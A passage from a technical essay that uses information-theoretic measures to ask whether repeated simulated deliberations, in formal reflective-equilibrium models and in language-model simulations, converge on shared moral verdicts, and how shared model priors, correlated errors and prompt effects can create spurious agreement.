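For single runs with 10% noise, the errors in the three-variable test add up to 0.272 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 26 bits. This bound is useless because a constant latent has an error of only 0.320 bits. For majorities of 11 runs, the errors add up to 0.008 bits and the bound falls to 0.78 bits. That is slightly better than the 0.993 bits for a constant latent, but far worse than the 0.007 bits the researcher gets by copying the first majority. If the true multiplier in the theorem's bound is 2, the bound would be 0.016 bits.

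For now, measuring deterministic errors directly makes more sense. But if no deterministic latent has a total error below half a bit, the theorem can still rule out any stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.005 bits.

The theorem also limits only the total error. For example, with single runs and 10% noise, a latent could copy the first run for a random 1% of engineers and be blank for the rest. This latent reduces the mediation error from 0.320 to 0.317 bits and has a stochastic redundancy error of 0.007 bits. Any deterministic latent that reduced the mediation error by at least that much would have a redundancy error of at least 0.680 bits, about 100 times as large.

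### Why large batches nearly always succeed

Runs of one procedure from the same saved state with independent seeds are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence of verdicts doesn't depend on their order. De Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite sequence of exchangeable yes/no verdicts behaves exactly like flips of a coin with an unknown bias, so the verdicts are independent given that bias.

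The sequence must be unlimited. If a hat contains one "yes" ticket and one "no" ticket, drawing both gives two exchangeable results that always differ, and no propensity can explain that. But we can imagine any number of runs for Dana.

The theorem therefore provides a perfect mediator without any assumption about what people are like, and a large enough batch reveals its value to any reasonable precision. Carol's coin, which has no values, had an approximate natural latent over large batches for the same reason.

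Success on batches may show little, because a different population can give the same results over three runs as the engineers who have a settled view. In this second population, 32% of engineers say yes in every run, 32% always say no, and the other 36% are evenly split, so each of their runs is a fair coin flip. Two runs by the same engineer match 64% + 18% = 82% of the time, as in the first population. All three of an engineer's runs match 73% of the time in both. Every combination of three verdicts also has the same probability in both, so the three-variable test gives 0.091 bits for each, and no amount of data with three runs per engineer could distinguish the populations.

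The populations begin to differ with four runs and differ clearly with 11, where all the runs agree for 31% of the engineers in the first population and 64% in the second. If the researcher records the exact number of yeses in each batch, the second population has an excellent natural latent, with the values "always yes", "always no" and "split". It has 1.58 bits of entropy, and one batch leaves only 0.004 bits of uncertainty about it. But for more than a third of the engineers, the value is "split", which means they have no stable view.

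Recording only the majority verdict would reveal the problem. The majority of 11 fair coin flips is equally likely to be heads or tails, so two majorities in the second population match only 82% of the time, however large the batches are. Comparing majorities therefore tests for something closer to a shared verdict, while comparing exact counts tests for a shared propensity.

Even a majority vote across runs can make a weak tendency look like a firm view. Suppose half of all engineers say yes in 60% of their runs and the other half say no in 60% of theirs. One run leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which way an engineer leans, the majority of 11 runs leaves 0.81 bits, and the majority of 101 leaves about 0.14. With thousands of runs in each batch, the majority would be an almost perfect natural latent, although two runs of the same engineer would disagree nearly half the time.

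Redundancy across single runs is a much stronger claim, because it means that Dana would reach the same conclusion almost regardless of how her reflection went. It is also hard to satisfy. If yes and no are equally common and two runs disagree just 1% of the time, knowing one run's answer still leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Few people's reflections on a hard moral question are likely to be that consistent.

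A sensible compromise is to report the errors at several batch sizes. With 10% noise, the uncertainty about V falls from 0.469 bits for one run to 0.184 for the majority of three runs, 0.071 for five and 0.004 for eleven. Such a rapid fall suggests a fairly settled view with some noise. If the uncertainty becomes small only with batches of a thousand, the researcher has probably found just a slight tendency.

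### Estimating bits from limited data

All these figures require knowing the true probabilities, but in practice the researcher has only counts. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It works well for one yes/no question and 1,000 engineers, because two unrelated runs will seem to share only about 0.0007 bits on average and rarely more than 0.003.

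The plug-in estimate of mutual information fails badly for ten yes/no questions. Each run then has 1,024 possible answer patterns, so there are more than a million possible pairs, and 1,000 engineers can produce at most 1,000 of them. If every answer is a fair coin flip, the two runs share no information, but the estimate is about 8.3 bits. Almost every pair occurs only once, so within this data you can usually tell the second pattern from the first. If no pattern repeated, the estimate would be log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10 bits.

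If the two runs instead always agree on all ten questions, the true mutual information is 10 bits and the estimate is about 9.2. Complete noise and perfect agreement therefore give estimates less than 1 bit apart.

For small tables there is a standard correction. If the two variables have k₁ and k₂ possible values and there are n people, noise adds roughly

(k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1) / (2n ln 2)

bits to the estimate. With 1,000 people, that is 0.035 bits for three yes/no questions, which the researcher can simply subtract. For ten questions the formula gives 755 bits, an absurd number that shows the correction no longer applies.

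Shuffling the data exposes the problem, because the shuffled runs will also seem to share about 8.3 bits. Subtracting that amount doesn't fix the estimate, because perfect agreement would then appear as less than 1 bit. The researcher would do better to estimate something simpler, for which 1,000 people provide enough data. She could analyse one question at a time, or combine the questions into a few categories that she chose beforehand. She could also count how often all ten answers match, which would happen about once in 1,000 pairs by chance and every time under perfect agreement.

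Another remedy is to train a model on some of the engineers to predict the second run from the first, then test it on the rest. The model's average log loss on the new engineers, in bits, can't be lower than the true conditional entropy except by chance, so overfitting makes the runs look less related rather than more. A poor model may still miss a real connection, so it helps to check that the whole procedure can find a known latent in artificial data.

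Noise can also make redundancy errors look too small. Majorities of 11 runs disagree so rarely that more than half of all studies with 1,000 engineers would contain no disagreements. The plug-in estimate would then be exactly zero, although the true error is 0.007 bits. If all 1,000 pairs match, the mismatch rate is probably below 0.3%, but that still allows an error of up to 0.03 bits. To show with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.01 bits, the researcher would need about 3,500 engineers with no mismatches.

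### Reading a failed test

A failed test can help identify what went wrong, because different problems produce different patterns in the results. Some of the patterns below look like successes but should count as failures.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Runs share no information, and verdicts vary widely | Who deliberates makes no difference to the verdict, or the coding has removed the difference |
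| Runs share no information, and nearly all verdicts are the same | Everyone converges, or the question allows only one respectable answer |
| All errors in the three-variable test are near zero, but pairs of runs share nothing | The runs are unrelated and pass trivially |
| Redundancy error is small, mediation error is large | The latent is only part of what the runs share |
| Mediation error is small, redundancy error is large | The latent includes details of particular runs, or the runs have only a partial similarity |
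| Single runs fail, but small batches succeed | People have fairly settled views, with some noise |
| Counts agree between large batches, but majorities often don't | Many people are evenly split |
| Shuffled data give equally good results | There are too many categories for the number of people |
| Errors are small only for the people used to choose the latent | The rule fits accidents of the sample |
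| The latent fits some pairs of runs but not others | Only some runs share it, perhaps because they came from the same simulator |
| A slight change to the simulator produces a very different latent | The two versions disagree about rare events, as in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* |

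## Samples from formal models of moral reflection

The most transparent source of sampled deliberations is a computer model of reflective equilibrium, because anyone can read every rule that led to an outcome.

Reflective equilibrium is a method in which a person adjusts her particular judgments and general principles until they fit each other. Suppose Dana believes she ought to do as much good as she can, but also that she may put her own children first. She could give up the judgment or change the principle, then check the result against the rest of her views. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, and John Rawls later named it. A common objection is that people who start with different views will end with different views. This is a claim about redundancy, and neither side had data on it until recently.

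### How the model works

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a program. The topic is a fixed list of sentences with fixed logical links between them. A simulated person accepts, rejects or has no view on each sentence, and these attitudes are her commitments. She also has a theory, a consistent set of sentences from the same list that serve as her principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from these principles.

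Three measures determine how good her position is:

- Account is how closely the theory's content matches her commitments.
- Systematicity is how much content the theory gets from how few principles.
- Faithfulness is how far she has kept the commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is the size of the failure. For account, the program counts 1 point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which she has no view. It then divides by the number of sentences. For faithfulness, it counts the starting commitments she has dropped or reversed and divides in the same way. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the content, so any theory with a single principle gets a perfect 1. In the main examples, the total score is

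Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The simulated person first chooses the theory that scores highest with her starting commitments. She then chooses the commitments that score highest with that theory. She alternates between the two steps until neither changes anything. When several options tie for best, she keeps her present one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. The process always ends, because every change raises the score and there are finitely many positions.

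### One start, two conclusions

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences that have no content, only logical links. Sentences about Dana can fill the same places:

| Sentence | Start | One end state | The other end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana ought to do as much good as she can | – | Yes | No |
| She owes most to the people closest to her | – | No | Yes |
| She ought to give at least 10% of her income | Yes | Yes | – |
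| She ought to send her money wherever it does most good | Yes | Yes | No |
| She ought to save a neighbour's child from drowning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She may put her own children first | Yes | No | Yes |
| She ought to look after her parents | Yes | – | Yes |

Each of the first two sentences implies everything else in one of the end states. Neither covers all five of Dana's starting judgments, and they contradict each other.

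At the first step, two theories tie for best. One combines "she owes most to the people closest to her" with the 10% duty, and the other combines "as much good as she can" with the duty to her parents. Suppose the first is chosen at random, which scores 0.970. Dana then gives up the view that her money should go wherever it does most good, which raises the score to 0.987. The 10% duty is now an extra principle that supports nothing else, so she removes it from her theory (0.991) and then from her commitments (0.992). No further change improves the score.

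If the tie had gone the other way, she would have ended up believing she ought to give 10%. The two sides are symmetrical, so each end state has a 50% chance. For an observer who knows where she started, two runs are independent coin flips and have only a trivial natural latent, and a large batch would show only that she is evenly split.

Other starting beliefs give more stable results. If Dana begins with only the 10% duty, the view about where to send her money and the duty to the drowning child, she always adopts the principle of doing as much good as she can. She reaches the same end state if she also starts with the belief that she owes most to those closest to her, because she drops that belief to remove the contradiction.

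Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random starts with the same seven sentences. In 95% of cases it reached the highest possible score for that start. In three-quarters of those cases, the final theory implied exactly the final commitments, a condition they call a full equilibrium.

### How often runs agree

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on a much larger scale. He generated 13,000 random sets of links between seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He changed the weights to 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, because a search had shown that these weights often led to full equilibrium. He tracked every possible way of resolving ties.

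Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to exactly one, so they would give the same result every time. In 2,444 pairs, both starts had a single end state, and in 27% of those pairs the two end states were the same. These percentages exclude the nearly half of starts that never reached full equilibrium. Freivogel argues that only full equilibria justify a person's views, which is a reasonable ground for excluding the rest, but excluding them may make reflection look more orderly than it is.

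Partial agreement was more common. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%, though 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of links and tried every possible start, 2,186 for each. In the median set, 870 starts led to full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different end states. Identifying one of 870 starts takes 9.8 bits, and identifying one of 22 end states takes at most 4.5, so reflection removed more than half of the information that distinguished one person from another. Even so, in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in some end state and rejected in another, so reflection settled no question across the full range of starts. Real people don't begin from every logically possible position, so they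 might agree on more.

### The errors in bits

Freivogel's counts are detailed enough to limit the uncertainty about a run from a known start. In 3,940 pairs, both starts led to at least one full equilibrium. Matching each end state of one start with each end state of the other gave 7,368 combinations. As 2,444 of the pairs had only one combination, the other 1,496 had an average of 3.3. Uncertainty is greatest when the combinations are equally likely, so the average uncertainty about one run's end state is at most

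½ × (1,496 / 3,940) × log₂ 3.3 = 0.33 bits

An observer who has seen only the end state of another run from the same start knows less, because many starts can lead to that end state. The exact redundancy error depends on probabilities that Freivogel doesn't report. But suppose every start with several possible end states had two, equally likely. Two runs from the same start would match 88% of the time. With 22 possible end states, seeing one run would leave at most about 1.0 bit of uncertainty about the other. The end state would be a fairly good natural latent over runs by one person, though far from a perfect one.

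For different starts, the 27% match rate is misleading. If an observer knows the logical links and the two starts are independent, the end states are independent too, and they match only because there are so few of them. Learning Ben's conclusion would then reveal nothing about Dana's. Two independent draws that match 27% of the time each have at least −log₂ 0.27 = 1.9 bits of uncertainty, all of which would remain. (Freivogel spread his pairs evenly from very similar to very different, so this figure is approximate.)

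### How much depends on the settings

Freivogel repeated the analysis with other weights:

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Successful starts with one end state | Pairs of starts with the same end state | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of end states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
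| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

From the bottom row to the top, agreement between runs with the same starting point hardly changes, but agreement between runs with different starting points more than doubles. Freivogel's explanation is that demanding simple, powerful theories leaves fewer to choose from. How much people converge therefore depends partly on how much they ought to value simplicity in ethics, which cannot be determined from the model.

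In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) varied the settings more widely, testing 576,000 combinations of weights, links, starts and versions of the model. They counted every end state, including those that fell short of full equilibrium. In the original version, with weights of 0.1 for account and 0.8 for systematicity, a single start led to 17 different end states on average, so the uncertainty about where a run from a known start would end could be as high as 4.1 bits. With those two weights reversed, the average was about 1 and the uncertainty was at most 0.6 bits. A likely reason is that all theories with one principle have perfect systematicity, so many of them tie when the other weights are low.

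In the original model, a person compares every possible theory at each step. In the local version, she can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time, which is a more human way of searching. The share of end states with the highest possible score fell from 76% in the original model to 33% in the local version, because people got stuck in positions that no single change could improve.

Replacing 1 − x² with 1 − x makes the outcome depend on which of two weights is larger, as Freivogel and Cacean explain in the report's closing chapter, *Summary*. If faithfulness has more weight than account, the best positions keep every starting commitment, so two people who contradict each other at the start still do so at the end. If account has more weight, the best theories always match the commitments exactly. Beisbart and colleagues gave no particular reason for squaring x, though that choice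 can determine whether reflection ever changes anyone's mind.

### One case at a time

People seldom have all the relevant cases in front of them when they begin reflecting. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which each person meets cases one by one. A case consists of five yes/no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. For some cases, the person has an intuition to accept or reject the case. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. She never reverses a verdict.

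A version with four features shows how this can lead two people to different principles. Suppose Dana's central case for a duty to help is someone nearby whom she can help effectively and with little effort, but whose life is not at risk. She then considers someone far away whom she could help just as effectively and easily, and whose life is at risk. She feels that she ought to help, but this case differs from her central one in two features, and her tolerance is one. She can bring it within her principle by making the central case either distant or life-threatening. Each new principle covers five cases, but they have only two in common. For example, only the second requires her to make a great effort to save someone nearby.

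With five features, there are 128 possible non-trivial end states, or 7 bits. In communities of ten people who had little in common at the start, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found close to ten different end states on average. Ten people choosing at random among the 128 would reach 9.7 different end states on average, so there is no sign that knowing one person's end state would help much in predicting another's.

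Giving everyone the same starting principle increased agreement more than anything else. Communities agreed most when their members also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the same features as most important, had the same number of intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts in the same way. Some of these communities reached a single end state, but others still split. More intuitions led to more disagreement, even when everyone had the same ones, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. People who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than those who moved the central case, but largely because they could reach only four end states.

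This is much less encouraging than Freivogel's result for runs from one starting point. The procedure plausibly explains the difference, since an early choice in the case-by-case model restricts every later one. Real deliberation is probably closer to the case-by-case model in this respect, although people can reverse a bad early verdict.

### Agreement that comes from the logic

Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, applied the local version of the first model to a question from Rawls. Rawls hoped that citizens of a free society with different comprehensive doctrines (general moral or religious outlooks) could all accept one political conception of justice, each for reasons from within their own doctrine. Lohse's model has 17 sentences: four doctrines, 12 everyday moral judgments and one political conception. Everyone starts with a random set of everyday judgments.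 Lohse tried 70 patterns of links between the doctrines and the conception, and ran 1,000 deliberations for each.

On average, 34.7% of runs ended in acceptance of the political conception, but the rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the pattern. If all four doctrines implied the conception, 74.5% accepted it. If none had any connection to it, nobody did. The rate was about 100% when *rejecting* any doctrine implied the conception, because most people rejected more doctrines than they accepted. (Lohse doubts that real doctrines could have that kind of link.)

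Lohse warns that these rates are not the probability that a whole society agrees. If ten citizens each had an independent 74.5% chance of accepting the conception, all ten would accept it only 5% of the time.

Lohse's figures allow a rough calculation of the mutual information between two runs, each for a different person, that use the same pattern. The acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across patterns, so both runs end in acceptance with probability 0.347² + 0.37² = 0.26. Their outcomes match 82% of the time and share 0.27 bits of information, even though the two people start from unrelated judgments. Given the pattern, the runs are independent, so all the shared information is about links that Lohse put into the model.

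Whether such agreement is genuine depends on whether the links between principles and specific judgments are real. If doing as much good as she can requires Dana to give 10%, then people who accept the principle *should* agree about the 10%. If the modeller only assumed this link, the agreement reflects the modeller's opinion. The simulated outcomes are the same in both cases.

### What happens to Dana in these models

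The simulated deliberator learns no new facts, meets nobody, and encounters only arguments that were in the program from the start. She can't reword a sentence or decide that the list addresses the wrong question. In the first model, the only randomness is in how ties are broken, so nothing corresponds to a friend's remark or a book read at the right moment. The high agreement between runs from the same start therefore occurs with nearly all the usual sources of variation missing.

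It isn't clear whether more realism would make runs more or less repeatable. Freivogel expects longer lists of sentences to produce more ties and more end states. But many ties occur only because the program treats all commitments as equally strong. Beisbart and colleagues note that it would be easy to give them different strengths, which would probably break many ties and make runs more repeatable. Testing the original model on a realistic topic is impractical for now. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of a philosophical article on the trolley problem that needed 25 sentences. With that many, the program would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step.

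Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people would converge much more reliably if they could discuss their views. That may be true, but a whole discussion counts as one run, and a second run might end differently.

The starting points are also random, whereas real people share much of their upbringing and culture. Lohse suggests surveying people's actual judgments and using them as the starting points. This would make the simulated people more realistic, but someone would still have to write down every sentence and every link in advance. A language model can produce new considerations during a run without such a list, but the simulation would no longer have rules that anyone can read.

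## Samples from language models, and how a shared prior makes them agree

A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from probabilities it learned from a large collection of documents. A Dana simulated this way can read a book, object to it and end up with views that no programmer anticipated. Because the draws are random, the results also vary from run to run, which they mostly didn't in the models of reflective equilibrium.

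But every run uses the same learned probabilities, which may have a tendency, called the simulator prior (S), to favour a particular conclusion no matter who is supposed to be deliberating.

### From a profile to a verdict

A researcher starts with a description of the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a model about 128,000 characters of text per person, containing answers to over 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, cognitive abilities and demographics. Other researchers have used two-hour interviews. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a narrower method of giving the model a person's earlier judgments and, optionally, her explanations of them. For Dana, these could be past decisions about donations and her reasons for each.

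The simulated people can also be invented. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) listed every combination of a set of attributes, drew 500 of them at random, and paired simulated people who disagreed about a moral dilemma. After each reply from the other side, the prompt said that the simulated person could either update her verdict or keep it.

Next, the researcher writes the procedure into the prompt and runs it many times with different seeds. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At zero the model always takes the most probable word, which is enough on its own to make repeated runs nearly identical. Finally, she asks for a verdict, ideally outside the conversation so that the answer can't affect later turns. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, did this with groups of six simulated people, who each spoke once per round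 for three rounds and answered a private question before the debate and after every round.

Identical verdicts can hide differences in who supported them and why. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes a simulated ethics panel that had to choose a rule for allocating scarce ventilators. The designer ran it twice, replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a lawyer the second time. The same rule won 4–2 both times, but with different supporters and for different reasons. The simulated nurse, for instance, changed sides after the lawyer warned about the legal consequences of withdrawing a ventilator.

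### A perfect latent that ignores the person

Suppose the model pays no attention to Dana's profile. Whenever the prompt asks whether she ought to give 10% of her income, the run ends in S, just as it would for Ben. Then X₁ = X₂ = S, and

I(X₁;X₂|S) = 0 and H(S|Xᵢ) = 0

S satisfies mediation and redundancy with zero error. It has one bit of entropy if an observer considered yes and no equally likely beforehand. By the uniqueness theorem, any other exact natural latent over these runs is equivalent to S. Yet S contains no information about anyone's values. More runs wouldn't help, because they would all end in S too.

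Shuffling the data would expose this crude version, because shuffling changes nothing when all 1,000 simulated engineers get the same verdict. It would not expose a subtler version, in which the model takes only Dana's age, income and politics from her profile and returns whatever it associates with people like that. Verdicts then differ between engineers and match between runs of the same engineer, so shuffling destroys the agreement, as it should for a real personal value. But the latent is still a stereotype, and it too can have zero error.

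### Why a second simulator doesn't settle it

An obvious precaution is to repeat the study with a model from another company. Suppose both models ignore Dana, but over many questions with equally common yes and no answers, their priors agree 95% of the time. One model's verdict then leaves

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits

of doubt about the other's. The two share 0.714 bits of information, none of which came from Dana.

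Adding more simulators can make things worse, because a prejudice they share can then look like an almost perfect natural latent. If each simulator departs independently from a common verdict C about 2.6% of the time, any two simulators agree 95% of the time, and C mediates between them exactly. One simulator's verdict leaves 0.17 bits of uncertainty about C, but the majority verdict of five leaves only about 0.002, so C would be an almost perfect natural latent for two panels of five. Taking majorities removed the noise from Dana's settled view in the same way, and the calculation is the same when C is a shared prejudice.

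There is a standard way to discount such votes. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models, used as judges, was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By this formula that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

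### Where common priors come from

The most obvious source of the shared prior is the training text. All the major models learn from large parts of the public internet, so they absorb many of the same arguments and framings. Developers then use preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people (or other models) rate highly. If raters at several companies like the same tactful, balanced answer about charity, the companies' models will tend to converge on it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests both causes, along with similar architectures, but does not try to separate them.

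A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Two simulators may therefore seem independent when one was trained on the other's outputs. Even without distillation, text written by one model can end up in another's training data. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, mention this as a possible reason why models from different companies sometimes share whole phrases. They couldn't check, because developers keep the details of training secret.

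Using unrelated models only partly reduces shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Agreement was 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, so a researcher who picks the two best models available is probably also picking two of the most similar.

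Later work on judging tasks supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's.

The prompt is another common influence, and sometimes a very large one. Jang and colleagues asked a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, to choose between pairs of Korean policies, first with no profile and then as 640 Koreans with detailed profiles. These are the percentages that chose the first policy:

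| Choice | No profile | Full profiles | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, or higher parental-leave benefits | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Tax benefits for families, or cash | 0 | 11 | 56 |
| Adapting to climate change first, or changing energy sources first | 1 | 97 | 70 |
| Renewable-energy technology, or recycling technology | 100 | 12 | 51 |

On the first two questions, the profiles hardly changed the model's answers. On the other two, they moved nearly all the simulated people to the opposite side. So S depends on how the prompt presents the task, and a researcher can't measure it once without a profile and then subtract it.

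The last source is the researcher's own design. For convenience, a researcher may have one model play Dana, her friends and her tutor, then read the transcript and code the verdict. The same prior can then enter at every stage. When GPT-6-sol rated how well its own simulated debaters justified their views, it gave them 2.75 out of 3, while other judges gave 1.95. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially related ones, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. A judge coding Dana's ambiguous essays could likewise resolve them towards S and create agreement that the essays didn't contain.

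### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues tested over 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model at a high temperature and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's own answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence.

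Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded 0.8. This explains much of the effect but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Among 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that better prompts increase variety, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. Neither group collected answers from people, who may well have compared time to a river too.

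Questions with known answers avoid part of this difficulty. If two models give the same wrong answer, its truth can't explain their agreement. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

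But some shared errors come from the difficulty of the question rather than from shared training. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most shared errors to cases that are hard for every model. Mixing models removed some of the dependence between errors, but not the part due to these hard cases. A wrong answer about Colombian law that seems right to models might seem right to lawyers too. Moral questions have no answer key, so it is even harder to tell whether agreement on them comes from the models or from the question.

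Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison between models and people on moral questions in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognize them or side with the narrator. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. On average, the share of runs in which a GPT model found the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 25 percentage points. Mixing all ten models reduced the gap only to 22 points.

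The gap grew as people disagreed more, reaching about 34 points for the GPT models on the most divisive dilemmas. On an evenly split question, a gap that large means the model gives one verdict in 84% of its runs. Two runs then agree 73% of the time, compared with 50% for two people.

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of mentions by models but 35.2% of mentions by people, although the two groups' top-ten lists shared nine values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. These frequencies imply that two mentions drawn at random from the models' explanations would be of the same value about 10% of the time, compared with 2% or 3% for people. A free-text record of Dana's runs would therefore contain a good deal of agreement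 about autonomy whatever Dana thinks of it. Supplying the models with values sampled from human explanations on similar topics closed much of the gap in verdicts but raised the diversity of values by only 13%.

### What happens when models debate

In a debate, one participant can object to another, which might protect against a single prior. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 dilemmas from the same forum, chosen because commenters had disagreed about them. In one format, two models gave verdicts simultaneously, read each other's explanations, and could revise their verdicts for up to four rounds.

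The models' priors differed. In the first round between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 cleared the person asking in 79% of cases and Claude in 56%. They agreed immediately on 66% of the dilemmas, but if their verdicts had been independent, both would still have cleared the person about 44% of the time. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

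When the models spoke in turn, debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement within one round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. In a statistical model of all the debates, GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.7 times as high if another model had just given it in the same round, compared with 5.2 times for Gemini and 1.05 times for Claude. Nearly every debate with all three models speaking in turn ended in consensus, but that consensus can't be counted as three independent opinions.

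Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so they couldn't measure how often repeated debates would end the same way, and they describe their models as outdated. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. Irrelevant remarks had little effect on the models. But swapping the order of two arguments, one for an action and one against it, changed 13% to 22% of the verdicts, depending on the model. If yes and no were equally common, knowing the verdict from one order would leave between 0.56 and 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the verdict from the other. Varying the order can therefore remove some of the agreement that a fixed prompt produces.

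In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's own position as they debated. Jang and colleagues used the same type of debate to test whether newer models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, still show a similar drift. Between 35% and 50% of the Koreans they simulated changed sides over three rounds. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they began evenly split or unanimous for either side.

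Jang and colleagues repeated the debates as sealed monologues, in which each simulated person saw only her own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups finished in almost the same place as they had in the debates. Hearing from other people had therefore contributed little to the average result, although the debates had looked like convergence through argument.

A single line in the prompt restating a person's starting position had a much larger effect, and far fewer simulated people changed sides when it was included. Anyone simulating Dana must therefore choose between omitting the line, which may let her runs drift to the simulator's position, and including it, which may make them simply repeat the prompt. In another test, 81% to 93% of simulated people switched sides when they read an opposing argument labelled as their own previous turn.

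The drift can also go the same way in every model. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated people from the survey records of a Korean poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. With each of the six models tested, a majority of the simulated people favored halting construction after deliberating, whereas 59% of the real panel members who took a side wanted to resume it. A researcher comparing only the majority verdicts would have found complete agreement among models from four developers. All six models correctly reported the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the difference.

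### Simulated individuals and the people they represent

Digital twins offer a more direct test of whether a profile makes the runs depend on the person. Peng and colleagues gave new questions to 1,784 people and their twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
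|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| An empty profile | 0.734 | 0.08 |
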